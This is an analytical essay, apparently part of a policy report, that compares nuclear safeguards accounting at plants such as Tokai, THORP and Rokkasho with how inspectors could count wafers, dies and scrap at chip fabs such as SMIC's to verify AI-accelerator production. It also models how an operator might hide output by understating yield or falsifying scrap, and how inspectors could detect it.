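The first involved a plant at Tokai that made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium. Soon after it opened in 1988, the operator, PNC, noticed plutonium powder collecting in the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle the material. PNC and the US laboratory at Los Alamos built a system to measure this hold-up without taking the gloveboxes apart, but its flaws contributed to an overall uncertainty of about 15%. By 1994, MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium. Since 15% of that is about 10 kg, the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity, even if all 69 kg was stuck in the equipment.

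The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the gloveboxes and measure the plutonium directly, and PNC resisted. The dispute continued until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant and spent $100 million replacing old gloveboxes. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg. Most of the plutonium had been in the building, but establishing this took over two years after the disclosure, compared with the IAEA's goal of detecting a sudden diversion within a month.

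Operators can also underestimate hold-up badly. At a closed fuel plant in Cadarache, France, the operator had expected about 8 kg of plutonium in the gloveboxes. By October 2009 the clean-up had recovered 22 kg, and the French atomic energy commission thought the total could reach 39 kg.

The second Japanese case concerned the reprocessing plant at Tokai, which had operated since 1977. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the estimated amount in the spent fuel sent to it, a cumulative shortfall of about 25 significant quantities. A few months later Japan revised the shortfall to 59 kg, attributing 106 kg of the original figure to liquid waste, 12 kg to pieces of fuel cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay. Lyman questions how Japan could have calculated these amounts so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

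According to Nuke Info Tokyo's *Rokkasho and Proliferation Revisited*, the plant had separated about seven tonnes of plutonium over 25 years. The 59 kg still unexplained is about 0.8% of that total, which is within the IAEA's expected error of 1% but is more than seven significant quantities. The other 147 kg was explained by the same kinds of entry that a dishonest operator could use as MUF tuners. There is no sign that Japan used them that way, but inspectors could not have told honest entries from dishonest ones from the balance alone.

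At THORP, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, the accounts revealed a loss. A pipe leaked beside one of the two tanks where the plant measured incoming material. About 83 cubic metres of solution escaped, containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's safeguards staff noticed an anomaly in the accounts in March 2005, eight months after the leak began. Because several safety detectors were faulty, the anomaly was the first sign of the leak. Staff found the leak a month later, and the public learned of it in May.

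A leak of nearly 24 significant quantities of plutonium had gone unnoticed for most of a year, though nobody had stolen any. In 2001, the operator and Euratom, the European body that inspected the plant, had described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational. After the leak, the operator said its accounting system was designed to produce overall balances, not to track material promptly.

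### The dispute over accounting at large plants

Miller concluded in a 1990 paper that the IAEA could not meet its detection goal at large plants handling bulk plutonium. Using the 3.29σ formula, Miller calculated that the smallest loss accounting could reliably detect at Rokkasho was 246 kg. (With a throughput of exactly 8,000 kg and an error of 1%, the formula gives 263 kg.) The IAEA had used the same formula to set a more lenient target, based on what instruments could achieve at each plant. Lyman writes that the agency seems to have dropped this target by 1991, and suspects that dropping it helped conceal how poor the results were.

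Later critics reached the same conclusion. Lyman argued in 2005 that little progress had been made since Miller's paper, because the expected error for reprocessing was still 1%. The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists the same figure. Jones (2020) argues in *Can Bulk Nuclear Fuel Facilities Be Effectively Safeguarded?* that such plants should not be in states without nuclear weapons at all, partly because a state could also seize the material openly.

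The IAEA answers that accounting is only one layer of safeguards, and its glossary describes seals and surveillance as complements to it. In 2009, Johnson made the same calculation as the critics and got 80 kg for Rokkasho. Johnson wrote that this was why the IAEA "requires added assurance by additional measures", many of which inspectors could carry out on short-notice visits. Kuperman and colleagues replied in 2014 that these measures were not yet in place.

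The critics are right about the arithmetic, and Johnson did not dispute it. The case for several layers is also reasonable, since a diverter would have to defeat the cameras and seals as well as the accounts. But it is much harder to calculate the chance that a camera or a surprise visit will detect a diversion, so the IAEA cannot easily show that all the layers together reach 90–95%. The layers also depend on access. The team that developed Rokkasho's safeguards called full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator the most important factor in its success. Lyman objects that safeguards matter most when a state does not cooperate. An agreement on chips between rival powers would have to plan for that possibility.

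## Counting wafers through the fab

The discrepancies at Tokai came from powder and liquid, which could not be counted. A fab's wafers are numbered, so until they are sawn into dies, inspectors could check them by comparing lists of wafer numbers, without weighing or chemical analysis.

### Where to draw the boundaries

A fab's work falls into four stages, and each could be a material balance area.

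| Area | What enters | What leaves | Unit of account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer store | Blank wafers from suppliers | Blanks for production or testing | Wafers |
| Process line | Blanks from the store | Finished wafers and scrapped wafers | Wafers |
| Electrical test | Finished wafers | Tested wafers, each with a map of its good and bad dies | Wafers, with a result for each die |
| Cutting and packaging | Tested wafers | Packaged accelerators and rejected dies | Wafers, then dies, then accelerators |

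Each transfer between areas produces two records. If the store records sending 10,000 wafers to the line, the line should record receiving 10,000. Nuclear accounting calls a gap between the two figures a shipper/receiver difference. A small difference is normal for bulk material because each side makes its own measurement, but for numbered wafers it should be zero. The comparison is more valuable if the packaging plant belongs to another company, because both firms would have to report the same false figure to hide missing wafers.

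The IAEA relates the size of an area to how accurately its balance can be closed, and tries to put boundaries where seals and cameras can help show that the records are complete. On both grounds, the process line should be a single area. Dividing it would add little accuracy, because wafers keep their numbers throughout. Dividing it would also mean checking tens of thousands of extra transfers a month, because carriers loop around the floor.

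The accounting needs a boundary at the saw because the unit of account changes there from wafers to dies. *SEMI E142*, a summary by the factory-software company Kontron AIS, describes an industry standard for maps that give the result for each die on a wafer. The standard also covers the frames, strips and trays used in packaging, so the two sides of the boundary could already exchange records in a common format.

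### The records a fab already keeps

A laser mark on the back of a 300 mm wafer can identify it. SEMI (2016) specifies the mark as a grid of dots with an error-correcting code, so a machine can often read it despite minor damage. According to Barcodesoft, which sells marking software, the grid measures 1 mm by 4 mm. It holds an eight-character number from the wafer's supplier, a two-character supplier code, and two check characters.

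Fabs also track the carriers. IBM's fab in East Fishkill, New York, had 5,000 to 6,000 carriers in circulation, each with a radio tag, according to Automation World's *Making Every Chip Count* (2005). There were tag readers on every processing machine and along the overhead track. The tag identified only the carrier, so IBM used a database to link wafers to a carrier each time the carrier received a new set.

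A manufacturing execution system links these records. This software routes each carrier through the fab, gives each machine its instructions and logs the results. IBM's system could trace a faulty chip to the individual machines that had processed it and the time of each step.

Industry standards cover how the factory's software and machines exchange information about wafers. SEMI (2024) specifies how the factory system verifies a carrier's identity and slot map (the record of which slots hold wafers) when the carrier arrives at a machine. SEMI (2025) covers how the machine reports on the wafers inside it. A fab that uses both standards has a continuously updated account of each wafer's location, similar to what nuclear regulators have spent decades trying to get from reprocessing plants.

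The most detailed account of how well this works is *OCR strategy for successful 100% single-wafer tracking* (Semiconductor Digest, 2003), by an engineer at AMD's processor fab in Dresden. The fab's system tracked every wafer individually. The fab had more than 50 sorters, machines that move wafers between carriers and read their marks. The sorters shuffled the wafers to help engineers find the causes of defects, and the database had to update each wafer's slot more than 60 times during production. At every sort, the system compared the carrier, the occupied slots and all the wafer numbers with the database. If anything failed to match, it put the whole group of wafers on hold.

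The marks were hard to read mainly because new layers of material covered them. Nikon, which sells equipment for inspecting marks, also says they become harder to read as processing continues. In Dresden, a single unreadable wafer could put its whole group on hold, and this happened so often that AMD changed the rule. If one wafer in a carrier was unreadable but all the others matched, and the right slots were full, the system accepted the unread wafer automatically. This cut read failures and calls to technicians by more than half.

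The rule makes sense for a manufacturer, since the unread wafer is almost certainly the right one, but it is less suitable for an inspector. If each of the example fab's 1,200 carriers held one unread wafer, 4% of the stock would have no confirmed identity. Someone could replace a valuable wafer with a worthless one that had an illegible mark, and the sorter would accept it. Inspectors could detect such a swap by asking for a list of all automatically accepted wafers and examining them themselves.

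### Why these are the operator's books

The fab owns all these records and controls the database, the readers and the staff who correct errors. The software looks for accidental mistakes, and it has legitimate ways to override a check. For example, Critical Manufacturing's manual for its execution system, *Container E87 No Carrier Read*, describes a setting that accepts a carrier's identity without a reading when no reader is available.

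The marks don't prove a wafer's identity either, because anyone with suitable laser equipment could copy a valid number onto another wafer. The marks include check characters that can reveal a misreading, but these are not a secret signature. Inspectors would catch a copy if they found both wafers during the same count, but not if the original had already left the building.

Detailed records are still useful because they are harder to falsify consistently. To remove a wafer from the records, the operator would have to change the purchase record, the store's issue record, hundreds of machine logs and the measurements taken along the way. Nuclear inspectors look for similar inconsistencies between a plant's accounting records and its operating records. Like the paper trail for mask changes, these records would be more useful against dishonest employees than against a government, which could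 use software to generate a consistent false history or could keep a second set of books.

Inspectors therefore need some evidence that the fab does not control. They could read wafer marks with their own equipment, count wafers at the boundaries and compare the fab's purchases with the sales records of foreign wafer suppliers. They could also test the fab's readers with a carrier whose contents they already know, just as the IAEA sometimes gives nuclear operators reference samples to check how well they measure.

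### One month's balance

Suppose the example fab begins the month with 30,000 wafers in progress and starts another 10,000. It finishes 9,300 and scraps 450, which is fewer than its usual 700. The books should therefore show 30,250 wafers still on the line, but inspectors count only 30,230:

30,000 in progress + 10,000 started − 9,300 finished − 450 scrapped − 30,230 counted = 20 missing

This is the MUF equation with wafers instead of kilograms. Wafers are counted as items, so there is no σMUF to explain a gap of 20. People and machines do miscount, but a second count can correct that. The gap is therefore an anomaly that someone has to investigate. For a bulk material, the same gap would be unremarkable, because at the IAEA's 0.3% error for a uranium fuel plant, one standard deviation on 10,000 wafer starts would be 30 wafers.

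The inspectors would also know which wafers to look for, because they would compare the serial numbers in the books with the ones they had read, not just the totals. Suppose 26 wafers in the books are missing from the count, and the count includes six that are not in the books. The net gap is still 20, but there are 32 discrepancies to explain. Some of these may come in pairs, because a wafer with an illegible mark shows up both as a missing number and as an unknown wafer.

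A shortfall could have a simple, innocent explanation. The example fab finishes about 13 wafers an hour, so if it closed its list of finished wafers 90 minutes before the count's reference time, about 20 wafers would have left the line without appearing on the list. Inspectors would then find them in the next area, with the right numbers. A wafer might also have broken without anyone recording it, or been sent to a laboratory for analysis.

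The machine logs would help narrow these down. If all 20 wafers were last in the same carrier, somebody may have dropped it, and there should be fragments or a damage report. If they came from 20 different carriers and had all just completed the last step, theft would be more likely. The 20 wafers would contain about 900 good dies when finished.

The operator could also make the gap disappear by recording 470 scrapped wafers instead of 450, the fab's equivalent of a false discard.

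### Wafers that never become products

The balance above covers only wafers meant for sale. Fabs also use test wafers to check that a machine is working properly, and dummy wafers to fill empty positions in equipment that works best with a full load. When these wafers wear out, the fab or a contractor can strip and polish them for reuse.

Non-product wafers need their own account because a fab could use them to make chips that the main account would miss. If the example fab also kept 6,000 test and dummy wafers and secretly turned 1% of them into products each month, that would be 60 wafers a month, three times the gap in the worked balance, and none would appear among the declared starts. A heavily used dummy wafer might be too worn to make a working chip, but a new blank bought for testing might be good enough. The safest rule would be to record every blank that enters the building, whatever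 its stated purpose, and every later change of purpose.

Reclaimed wafers complicate the count because their ID numbers can change. In Dresden, reprocessed test wafers had their old marks crossed out and new ones added in a different place. Unless the records link the two numbers, one wafer disappears from the records and another appears. Nuclear operators handle this by "rebatching", which means recording a decrease under the old identity and a matching increase under the new one at the same time. If a contractor reclaims the wafers, inspectors could also compare the fab's shipments with the contractor's receipts.

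Engineering lots are groups of wafers that the fab uses to develop a process or try out a new design. Engineers cut up many of these wafers to examine under a microscope, and leave some in storage for months while they decide what to do with them. The wafers can contain working chips, so they need to be counted even though they are not for sale and may reveal the company's plans. If 2% of the example fab's starts were exempt engineering wafers, that would be 200 wafers a month, enough for 9,000 good dies at the normal yield. Inspectors could agree not to examine the designs too closely and still require a record of where every wafer went.

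Splitting and merging lots causes less trouble because the total number of wafers does not change. A fab might split a lot of 25 wafers into groups of 10 and 15 for different treatments and merge them later. The books list each wafer individually, so the grouping matters only for finding wafers.

Rework makes it harder for inspectors to estimate output from machine activity. When a lithography step goes wrong, the fab can often strip off the light-sensitive coating and print the layer again. The wafer count stays the same, but the machine logs an extra exposure. Suppose each of the example fab's 10,000 wafers needs 60 exposures, for a total of 600,000 a month. If 2% of those exposures need repeating, the machines make another 12,000, enough for 200 more wafers. An operator could therefore disguise the exposures for 200 undeclared wafers as rework. Machine activity is a useful check for large-scale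 cheating, but it is much less precise than a list of wafers.

### Taking inventory while the line runs

The operator of a busy fab would resist stopping for even a day to take inventory, let alone the week that a large nuclear plant needs. James (2026) reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that its quarterly revenue reached $3 billion for the first time. That is about $33 million a day across all its fabs.

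Inspectors could instead have the execution system list every wafer and its location at a chosen moment. They would check the carriers against the list over the next day or two, while production continued. In two days the example fab would start about 670 wafers and finish about 620, so the inspectors would have to adjust the list for both. They might see a carrier twice if it moved during the count, but they would recognise the wafer numbers and count it only once.

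Reading the marks would not take long. One batch reader for older 200 mm wafers reads all 25 marks in a carrier within a minute, according to htt's *New WaferReaderDivision Brochure is out!*. At the same speed, one 300 mm reader could read the example fab's 30,230 wafers in about 20 hours, and four could read them in about five. Bringing the carriers to the readers would probably take longer, especially since many carriers are only partly full. The readers would also have to keep the wafers clean, or the count would create scrap. Inspectors could finish sooner by reading only a random sample.

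Some wafers would be inside machines when the count began and might stay there for hours. Inspectors could list them and read their marks when they came out. The IAEA does something similar at reactors that run for more than a year between refuelings. During an annual inspection, it leaves the sealed core closed and relies on the operator's list of the fuel inside, then verifies the contents the next time the core opens. Fab machines open far more often than reactors, so the uncertainty would last hours instead of months.

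Counting wafers would take longer at a fab with less automation. RFID Journal's *German Semiconductor Maker Tracks Production With RFID, Ultrasound* describes an Infineon plant where workers carried boxes of wafers between production areas and each lot went through up to 500 steps. Infineon added a system to locate the boxes automatically. At a similar plant without such a system, inspectors would have to search more of the building.

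### The SMIC wafer bridge

The balance also depends on knowing where the fab ends. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) of the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that a bridge connects two of SMIC's fabs, with an automated overhead track that can move wafers between them. They call the two "effectively one fab", but US export controls treated them as separate. One building made advanced chips and was on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. The other could import many more tools because it officially ran only older processes.

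Patel and colleagues argue that the layout makes it easy for the buildings to share wafers and hard to believe that they don't. The layout is evidence that wafers could cross, but it doesn't show that any particular wafers did. McCaul (2024), in *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement*, identified SMIC South, the company's most advanced production line, as one end of the bridge. McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited SemiAnalysis for the bridge, so the letter is not independent confirmation. He also called for a comprehensive audit of SMIC's facilities and books, and for a pause in existing export licences if China refused. He wrote that US officials and companies had essentially no way to verify an illicit transfer, because China restricts their investigations.

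A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), which runs US export controls, changed its rules to add eight warning signs that exporters must look for. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), one is a physical connection between the customer's building and a fab that makes advanced chips. Unless the exporter resolves the concern through an official advisory opinion, the rule treats both buildings as one facility. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) still called the treatment of connected fabs a loophole and asked for stronger safeguards. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) noted that the government had also tightened its policy on SMIC, with a presumption that it would refuse licences for everything except items for making 200 mm wafers.

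These rules control exports of tools, but the bridge would create a similar problem for wafer accounts. If an agreement covered only the advanced building, wafers could start in the other one, cross the bridge for the most demanding steps and return before the monthly count. They would never appear among the advanced building's starts, finished wafers, scrap or stock, so its balance would still close at zero.

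Inspectors could make the bridge a key measurement point and read every wafer that crosses in either direction. This would leave most of the older fab outside the accounts, which China might prefer. But it would work only if the bridge were the only route, and workers could carry wafers through an ordinary door.

The other solution is to put both buildings in one balance area, as the IAEA can do with nuclear sites when that suits its verification needs. Movements across the bridge would then be internal and wouldn't affect the balance. But if the second building held 40,000 wafers, inspectors would have to account for about 70,000 instead of 30,000, and more than half would be in a building that officially made only older kinds of chip. A single area is still the better starting point, because the operator would have to show that the buildings were really separate.

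Even a rule that covered connected buildings would miss some neighbouring fabs. Patel and colleagues also describe Pengjin, which was building a fab across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker on the Entity List. They link both companies to Huawei. A van could carry sealed wafer carriers across the street, so common ownership may matter as much as a physical connection when inspectors decide which buildings to include.

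### Wafer counts and chip designs

Counting items is the part of nuclear accounting that transfers best to a fab, provided that the boundary is complete and inspectors have some independent way to check the operator's lists. But even a perfect wafer count does not show which design the fab printed. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC's 7-nanometre-class production includes both the Kirin 9000S, a phone processor, and the Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe 15 companies competing for this limited production.

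Suppose the example fab declares 4,000 of its monthly wafer starts for AI accelerators and 6,000 for phone chips, then secretly prints accelerators on 1,000 of the phone wafers. The wafer balance would not change, although the fab would make about 45,000 undeclared accelerator dies a month.

Mask records could help reveal the switch. Kontron AIS's *SEMI E109* describes a standard for tracking masks and their containers, similar to the standards for wafers and carriers. If the fab's logs also showed which mask printed each layer of each wafer, inspectors could compare those logs with the declared products. But these records would also come from the operator, and a mask's number does not prove what pattern is on it. Someone both sides trusted would have to compare the mask or the finished wafer with the declared design.

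## Counting good dies, failed dies and scrap

A fab can account for every wafer and still hide a large share of its chips. After electrical test, the material balance has to be in good dies instead of wafers. The number of good dies depends on the yield, which inspectors cannot determine by counting wafers.

### Candidate dies per wafer

The number of dies that fit on a wafer is a matter of geometry. *SIAM* (2021), a paper on simulating AI chips built from several dies, uses this estimate:

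candidate dies = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second allows for incomplete dies around the edge by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. For a 300 mm wafer and a 600 mm² die, the result is 117.8 − 27.2, or about 90, as in the example fab.

Inspectors could count the candidate dies on a single wafer instead of relying on the estimate, because the masks fix the layout and every wafer of one design carries the same number. Outsiders can also estimate the number closely without seeing a wafer. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the logic die of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator an area of 665.61 mm² and estimates that roughly 80 fit on a wafer, the same number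 the formula gives.

The example fab finishes 9,300 wafers a month, each with 90 candidate dies, for a total of 837,000 candidate dies. That total is almost as reliable as the wafer count, but the number of working dies is harder to determine.

### How yield depends on defects

A speck of dust or a badly printed line can ruin a die. The simplest yield model assumes that such defects land independently, with an average density D0 per square centimetre. A die of area A then has A × D0 defects on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance that it has none:

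yield = exp(−A·D0)

Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch, for example, may cross several neighbouring dies. For the same number of defects, clustering raises the yield, because more of them land on dies that were already bad. The negative binomial model allows for this with a clustering parameter, α:

yield = (1 + A·D0/α)^(−α)

A smaller α means more clustering, and a very large α gives the Poisson result. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips assembled from several dies, describes this formula as one of the most widely used. The table shows both models for a 600 mm² die, using an illustrative α of 2, and only the Poisson model for a die the size of a phone processor.

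| Defects per cm² | 600 mm², Poisson | 600 mm², negative binomial | 140 mm², Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74% | 76% | 93% |
| 0.10 | 55% | 59% | 87% |
| 0.20 | 30% | 39% | 76% |

*Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), a review of processors that fill an entire wafer, cites 0.09 defects per square centimetre for a 7-nanometre process at TSMC. It estimates that about 60% of 510 mm² dies would be free of defects.

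Yield models are not precise enough for inspectors to check a fab's declared yield by calculating the true yield from the defect density. Under the Poisson model, the example fab's 50% yield corresponds to 0.116 defects per square centimetre, and a 45% yield to 0.133. Inspectors would have to know the density to much better than 15% to tell the two apart. They would also have to know which formula to use. At 0.133 defects per square centimetre, the Poisson model gives a yield of 45%, but the negative binomial model with α = 2 gives 51%.

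Two designs of the same size can also have different yields. *CATCH* (2025), another tool for estimating chip costs, bases its yield formula on the "critical area", the part of the die where a defect would break a circuit, instead of the whole area. The critical area depends on how densely the designers have packed the wiring. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (Du, Huang and Zardini, 2026) treats the output of fabrication as a probability distribution, because it varies even when the design and the process stay the same.

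At Tokai, nuclear inspectors could compare the plutonium that the plant measured with a calculation of how much the reactors had produced. Inspectors at a fab can't calculate the number of good dies on a wafer in the same way, because no physical law fixes it.

### Half a million hidden dies a year

Suppose the example fab's true yield is 50%, but it declares 45%. It still makes 418,500 good dies a month, but declares only 837,000 × 45% = 376,650. The fab has hidden 41,850 good dies a month, or about 502,000 a year.

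The wafer balance would still close, because the fab would have started, finished, tested and cut every wafer it declared. The machine logs would contain no unexplained exposures. Only the test results for some of the dies would be false. To get as many dies by removing finished wafers, the operator would have to hide the loss of 930 wafers a month, a tenth of the fab's output.

Yields also vary when a fab reports them honestly. They usually start low for a new design and rise as engineers find the causes of defects. CSIS says that making more wafers speeds up this learning. Yields can also fall. Shilov writes in *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* that foreign suppliers' reluctance to service advanced machines in China has led to more equipment failures and more defective chips. Inspectors would have trouble telling whether a month of low yields was due to a broken machine or a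 false declaration.

An operator could understate yield without inventing a bad month. If the true yield rose from 45% to 50% over the spring and the fab kept declaring 45%, the records would show no sudden drop for anyone to question.

Yield is also one of a fab's most closely guarded secrets, because it reveals what each good chip costs to make and how the process compares with a rival's. A customer that buys whole wafers learns the yield on its own design, so inspectors could also ask for the customer's records. Those records would be less useful if the fab and the customer answered to the same government.

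If two fabs understate their yields by the same amount, the one with the lower yield hides a larger share of its good dies. Understating the yield by five percentage points hides one good die in 18 if the true yield is 90%, one in ten if it is 50%, and one in four if it is 20%. China's fabs have lower yields than TSMC's, so they would be harder to check even if both gave inspectors the same access.

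### Reported yields at SMIC

Most public estimates for Chinese AI chips concern N+2, SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process. CSIS, citing an unnamed source, reported in March 2025 that about 20% of Ascend 910B dies, or 16 per wafer, worked fully. A few weeks earlier, the Financial Times had reported a yield of nearly 40% for the Ascend 910C, which combines two of these dies. Tsai and Li wrote in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* that Huawei was aiming for 60%. CSIS's industry sources said the figure of nearly 40% was wrong.

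Other yield estimates fall in the same range. The bank Mizuho put the 910C's yield at around 30%, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Bloomberg later reported a yield of roughly 20% for the largest dies that SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

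The estimates may not all measure the same thing. A figure for the 910C could include packaging losses, and CSIS's sources said only about 75% of these accelerators survived that stage. CSIS also suggests that the Financial Times' sources may have counted dies that worked at reduced performance.

Phone processors offer a rough check on the yield estimates for AI dies. CSIS puts SMIC's yield at 50–70% for the chips in Huawei's Mate phones. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) gives the area of the Kirin 9030, a recent chip in that line, as about 140 mm² and finds that its N+2 predecessor is nearly the same size. If 20% of the 665.61 mm² AI dies work, the Poisson model implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre and a phone chip yield of 71%, while the negative binomial model with α = 2 gives 63%. If 40% work, both models give about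 80% for the phone chip, well above the CSIS range. The lower estimate for AI dies therefore fits better, although the phone figure comes from the same CSIS report and so is not independent evidence.

This disagreement would greatly affect the accounts. CSIS considers a hypothetical month in which SMIC devotes 50,000 wafers to Ascend chips, which it thinks unlikely. Those wafers would carry 4 million candidate dies, of which 800,000 would work at a 20% yield and 1.6 million at a 40% yield. Inspectors who knew the exact number of wafers but had only the public yield estimates could be wrong by 800,000 working dies a month.

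The source of an error can be hard to find from outside, as published forecasts show. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites a SemiAnalysis projection that half of SMIC's advanced capacity will produce over 5 million Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026, at a yield below 50%. The article puts SMIC's total advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Half of that for three months would be 90,000 wafers, with 7.2 million candidate dies, so 5 million good dies would require a yield of about 70%. At least one of the figures for capacity, yield and output must be wrong, but the arithmetic does not show which.

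A yield measured on one chip is also a poor guide to the next. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that Huawei reduced its logic dies from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950, probably to improve the yield. Under the Poisson model, with a constant 0.24 defects per square centimetre, the smaller die would raise the yield from 20% to 38%. A wafer would also hold about 143 dies instead of 80, so it would produce about 54 good ones instead of 16. Inspectors who still assumed a 20% yield would expect only 29 good dies, and the fab could keep the other 25 from every wafer.

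The real change is more complicated because the Ascend 950 uses SMIC's newer N+3 process. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, expects N+3 to have low yields on large data-centre dies but gives no figure (*Can China even build data center AI chips?*, 2026). In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues thought SMIC would very likely exceed the yields in their own forecast as its 7-nanometre processes matured. Neither prediction is precise enough to show whether a declared yield is off by five percentage points.

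### Counting the failures as well

The simplest remedy is to make the fab account for every candidate die, good or bad. The balance for the example fab would then be:

837,000 candidates = dies sent to packaging + failed dies in custody + dies taken for analysis

Yield no longer appears in the equation. If the fab declares a yield of 45%, it must be able to show inspectors 460,350 failed dies. If it has secretly used 41,850 of them, only 418,500 are left, and inspectors can find the shortage by counting.

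Packaging plants already handle dies in a way that would make this easier. Before sawing, they stick the wafer to a film stretched across a frame. After sawing, a machine picks the good dies off the film and leaves the failed ones in place. A photograph of the used film would show how many dies the machine had taken, and from which positions. At a 45% yield, films with 90 positions should average 40.5 gaps each. If the average is 45, somebody has taken more dies than the fab declared.

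The example fab would produce about 310 of these films a day, so cameras would probably have to do most of the counting. The plant would also have to keep failed dies on the film until someone had checked them. This would largely solve the problem of loose dies, because each failed die could still be identified by its position on a numbered wafer.

An operator could replace missing good dies with worthless ones. The 700 wafers that the example fab scraps each month carry 63,000 die positions, more than enough to replace 41,850 good dies. Substitutes of the same design would be hard to spot by eye. Inspectors would need to test or examine some of the failed dies, and the scrapped wafers would also have to be in custody.

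The same method works after packaging. *Chiplet Actuary* calculates the overall yield of a conventional chip by multiplying the yields for wafers, dies, packaging and final test, and an operator could understate any of them. Suppose the example fab sends all 418,500 good dies to packaging, one for each accelerator, and 80% survive. If the packaging plant declared 75%, it could hide 20,925 finished accelerators a month. Inspectors could ask to see every failed package, and packages are easier to count than dies. They could also compare the number of packages with the number of memory stacks the plant had received.

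### Testing wafers again

Inspectors could also measure the yield themselves by watching the fab test a random sample of wafers. Suppose wafer yields have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of 100 wafers would then have a standard error of 10/√100, or 1 point. If the true yield were 50%, a declaration of 45% would be about five standard errors below the sample average, a gap that chance could hardly explain.

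Inspectors would need a smaller sample, about 44 wafers, to detect a lie of that size with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate. A one-point understatement would hide 8,370 good dies a month, or about 100,000 a year, and inspectors would need to test about 1,000 wafers a month to detect it at the same standard.

Inspectors can do better by comparing results die by die. They would choose wafers that the fab had already tested, retest them before sawing, and look for dies that the fab had recorded as failures but that now passed. Differences between wafers would no longer matter, because inspectors would compare each wafer with its own records. If the operator had spread the false failures evenly, each wafer would have four or five, and inspectors would find about 45 in ten wafers. In an honest fab, some borderline dies would also change from fail to pass, but about as many should change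 from pass to fail.

The operator might instead falsify all the results on some wafers. To hide 41,850 dies, it would have to write off every good die on about 930 wafers, or one in ten. A random sample of 29 wafers would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

These calculations assume that nobody has rigged the test. The fab or its customer normally writes the test program, and could make it fail a certain number of good dies every time. Repeating the test would not remove this calibration error, so inspectors would have to check the program and the pass limits or bring a wafer with known results. Repeated testing also marks the dies, because the needles leave a small mark on each contact, and too many marks can make it harder to connect the die in packaging.

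### Identity codes on dies

Many processors already carry an electronic identity code. The manufacturer writes it into fuses on the die, often during electrical test, and it may include the production lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer. Inspectors could read the code from a finished accelerator and trace it back to the fab's records.

The most useful code for inspectors to find on an accelerator in a data centre would be that of a die the fab had recorded as a failure. It would be evidence of a false entry, and inspectors would not need to measure yields to get it. One such chip might reflect a clerical mistake, but several from different wafers would be hard to explain.

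The fab writes the codes, so it could leave a hidden die blank or give it the code of a declared one. Inspectors would notice the duplicate only if they saw both chips or had records of both. Some failed dies can't be read electronically because they don't power up. Codes also can't reveal an accelerator in a data centre that inspectors never visit. They would work best alongside a complete count of failed dies, to catch substitutions.

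### Dies with faulty parts switched off

A die with a defect may still be useful. AI processors consist largely of identical blocks, and the manufacturer can switch off faulty blocks and sell the die. Nvidia's H100 design, for example, has 144 blocks, but the main version uses 132 and a slower version 114.

This practice makes "yield" ambiguous. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) calculates both a basic yield and an "effective yield" that includes chips whose faulty parts are spare or tolerated. The difference can be large. With a Poisson yield of 50%, the average die has 0.69 defects, and about 35% of dies have exactly one. If three quarters of the die is blocks that the manufacturer can switch off, about 26% of all dies have a single defect that falls in one of those blocks.

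In the example fab, that would be about 218,000 additional usable dies a month, five times the number hidden by understating the yield. The operator would not have to falsify anything if the agreement counted only perfect dies. CSIS reports that Huawei's customers, unlike Nvidia's, have little interest in degraded chips, but a government trying to get around a limit might be less selective.

The agreement would therefore have to define a usable die by its performance, for example as one that reaches a minimum computing speed, however many of its blocks are switched off. Slower dies could count as fractions of a full one. Any die above the minimum would go into the accounts as a product, even if the company had no plans to sell it.

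Inspectors would also need to know whether a block was permanently disabled. Manufacturers sometimes switch off working parts to fill orders for a cheaper version. In 2009, some owners of AMD's three-core Phenom II processors found they could re-enable the disabled fourth core by changing a motherboard setting. If an AI accelerator's blocks could be restored the same way, a fab could declare slow chips and let the customer turn them into fast ones.

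### Why scrap is the easiest place to hide a loss

A dishonest fab would probably use scrap more than any other entry to make its books balance, much as a nuclear operator might adjust an entry to hide material unaccounted for (MUF). Every fab produces scrap, the amount varies from month to month, and the operator decides what to reject. Destroying scrap also removes the evidence, so someone who questions a record six months later may find only a line in a database.

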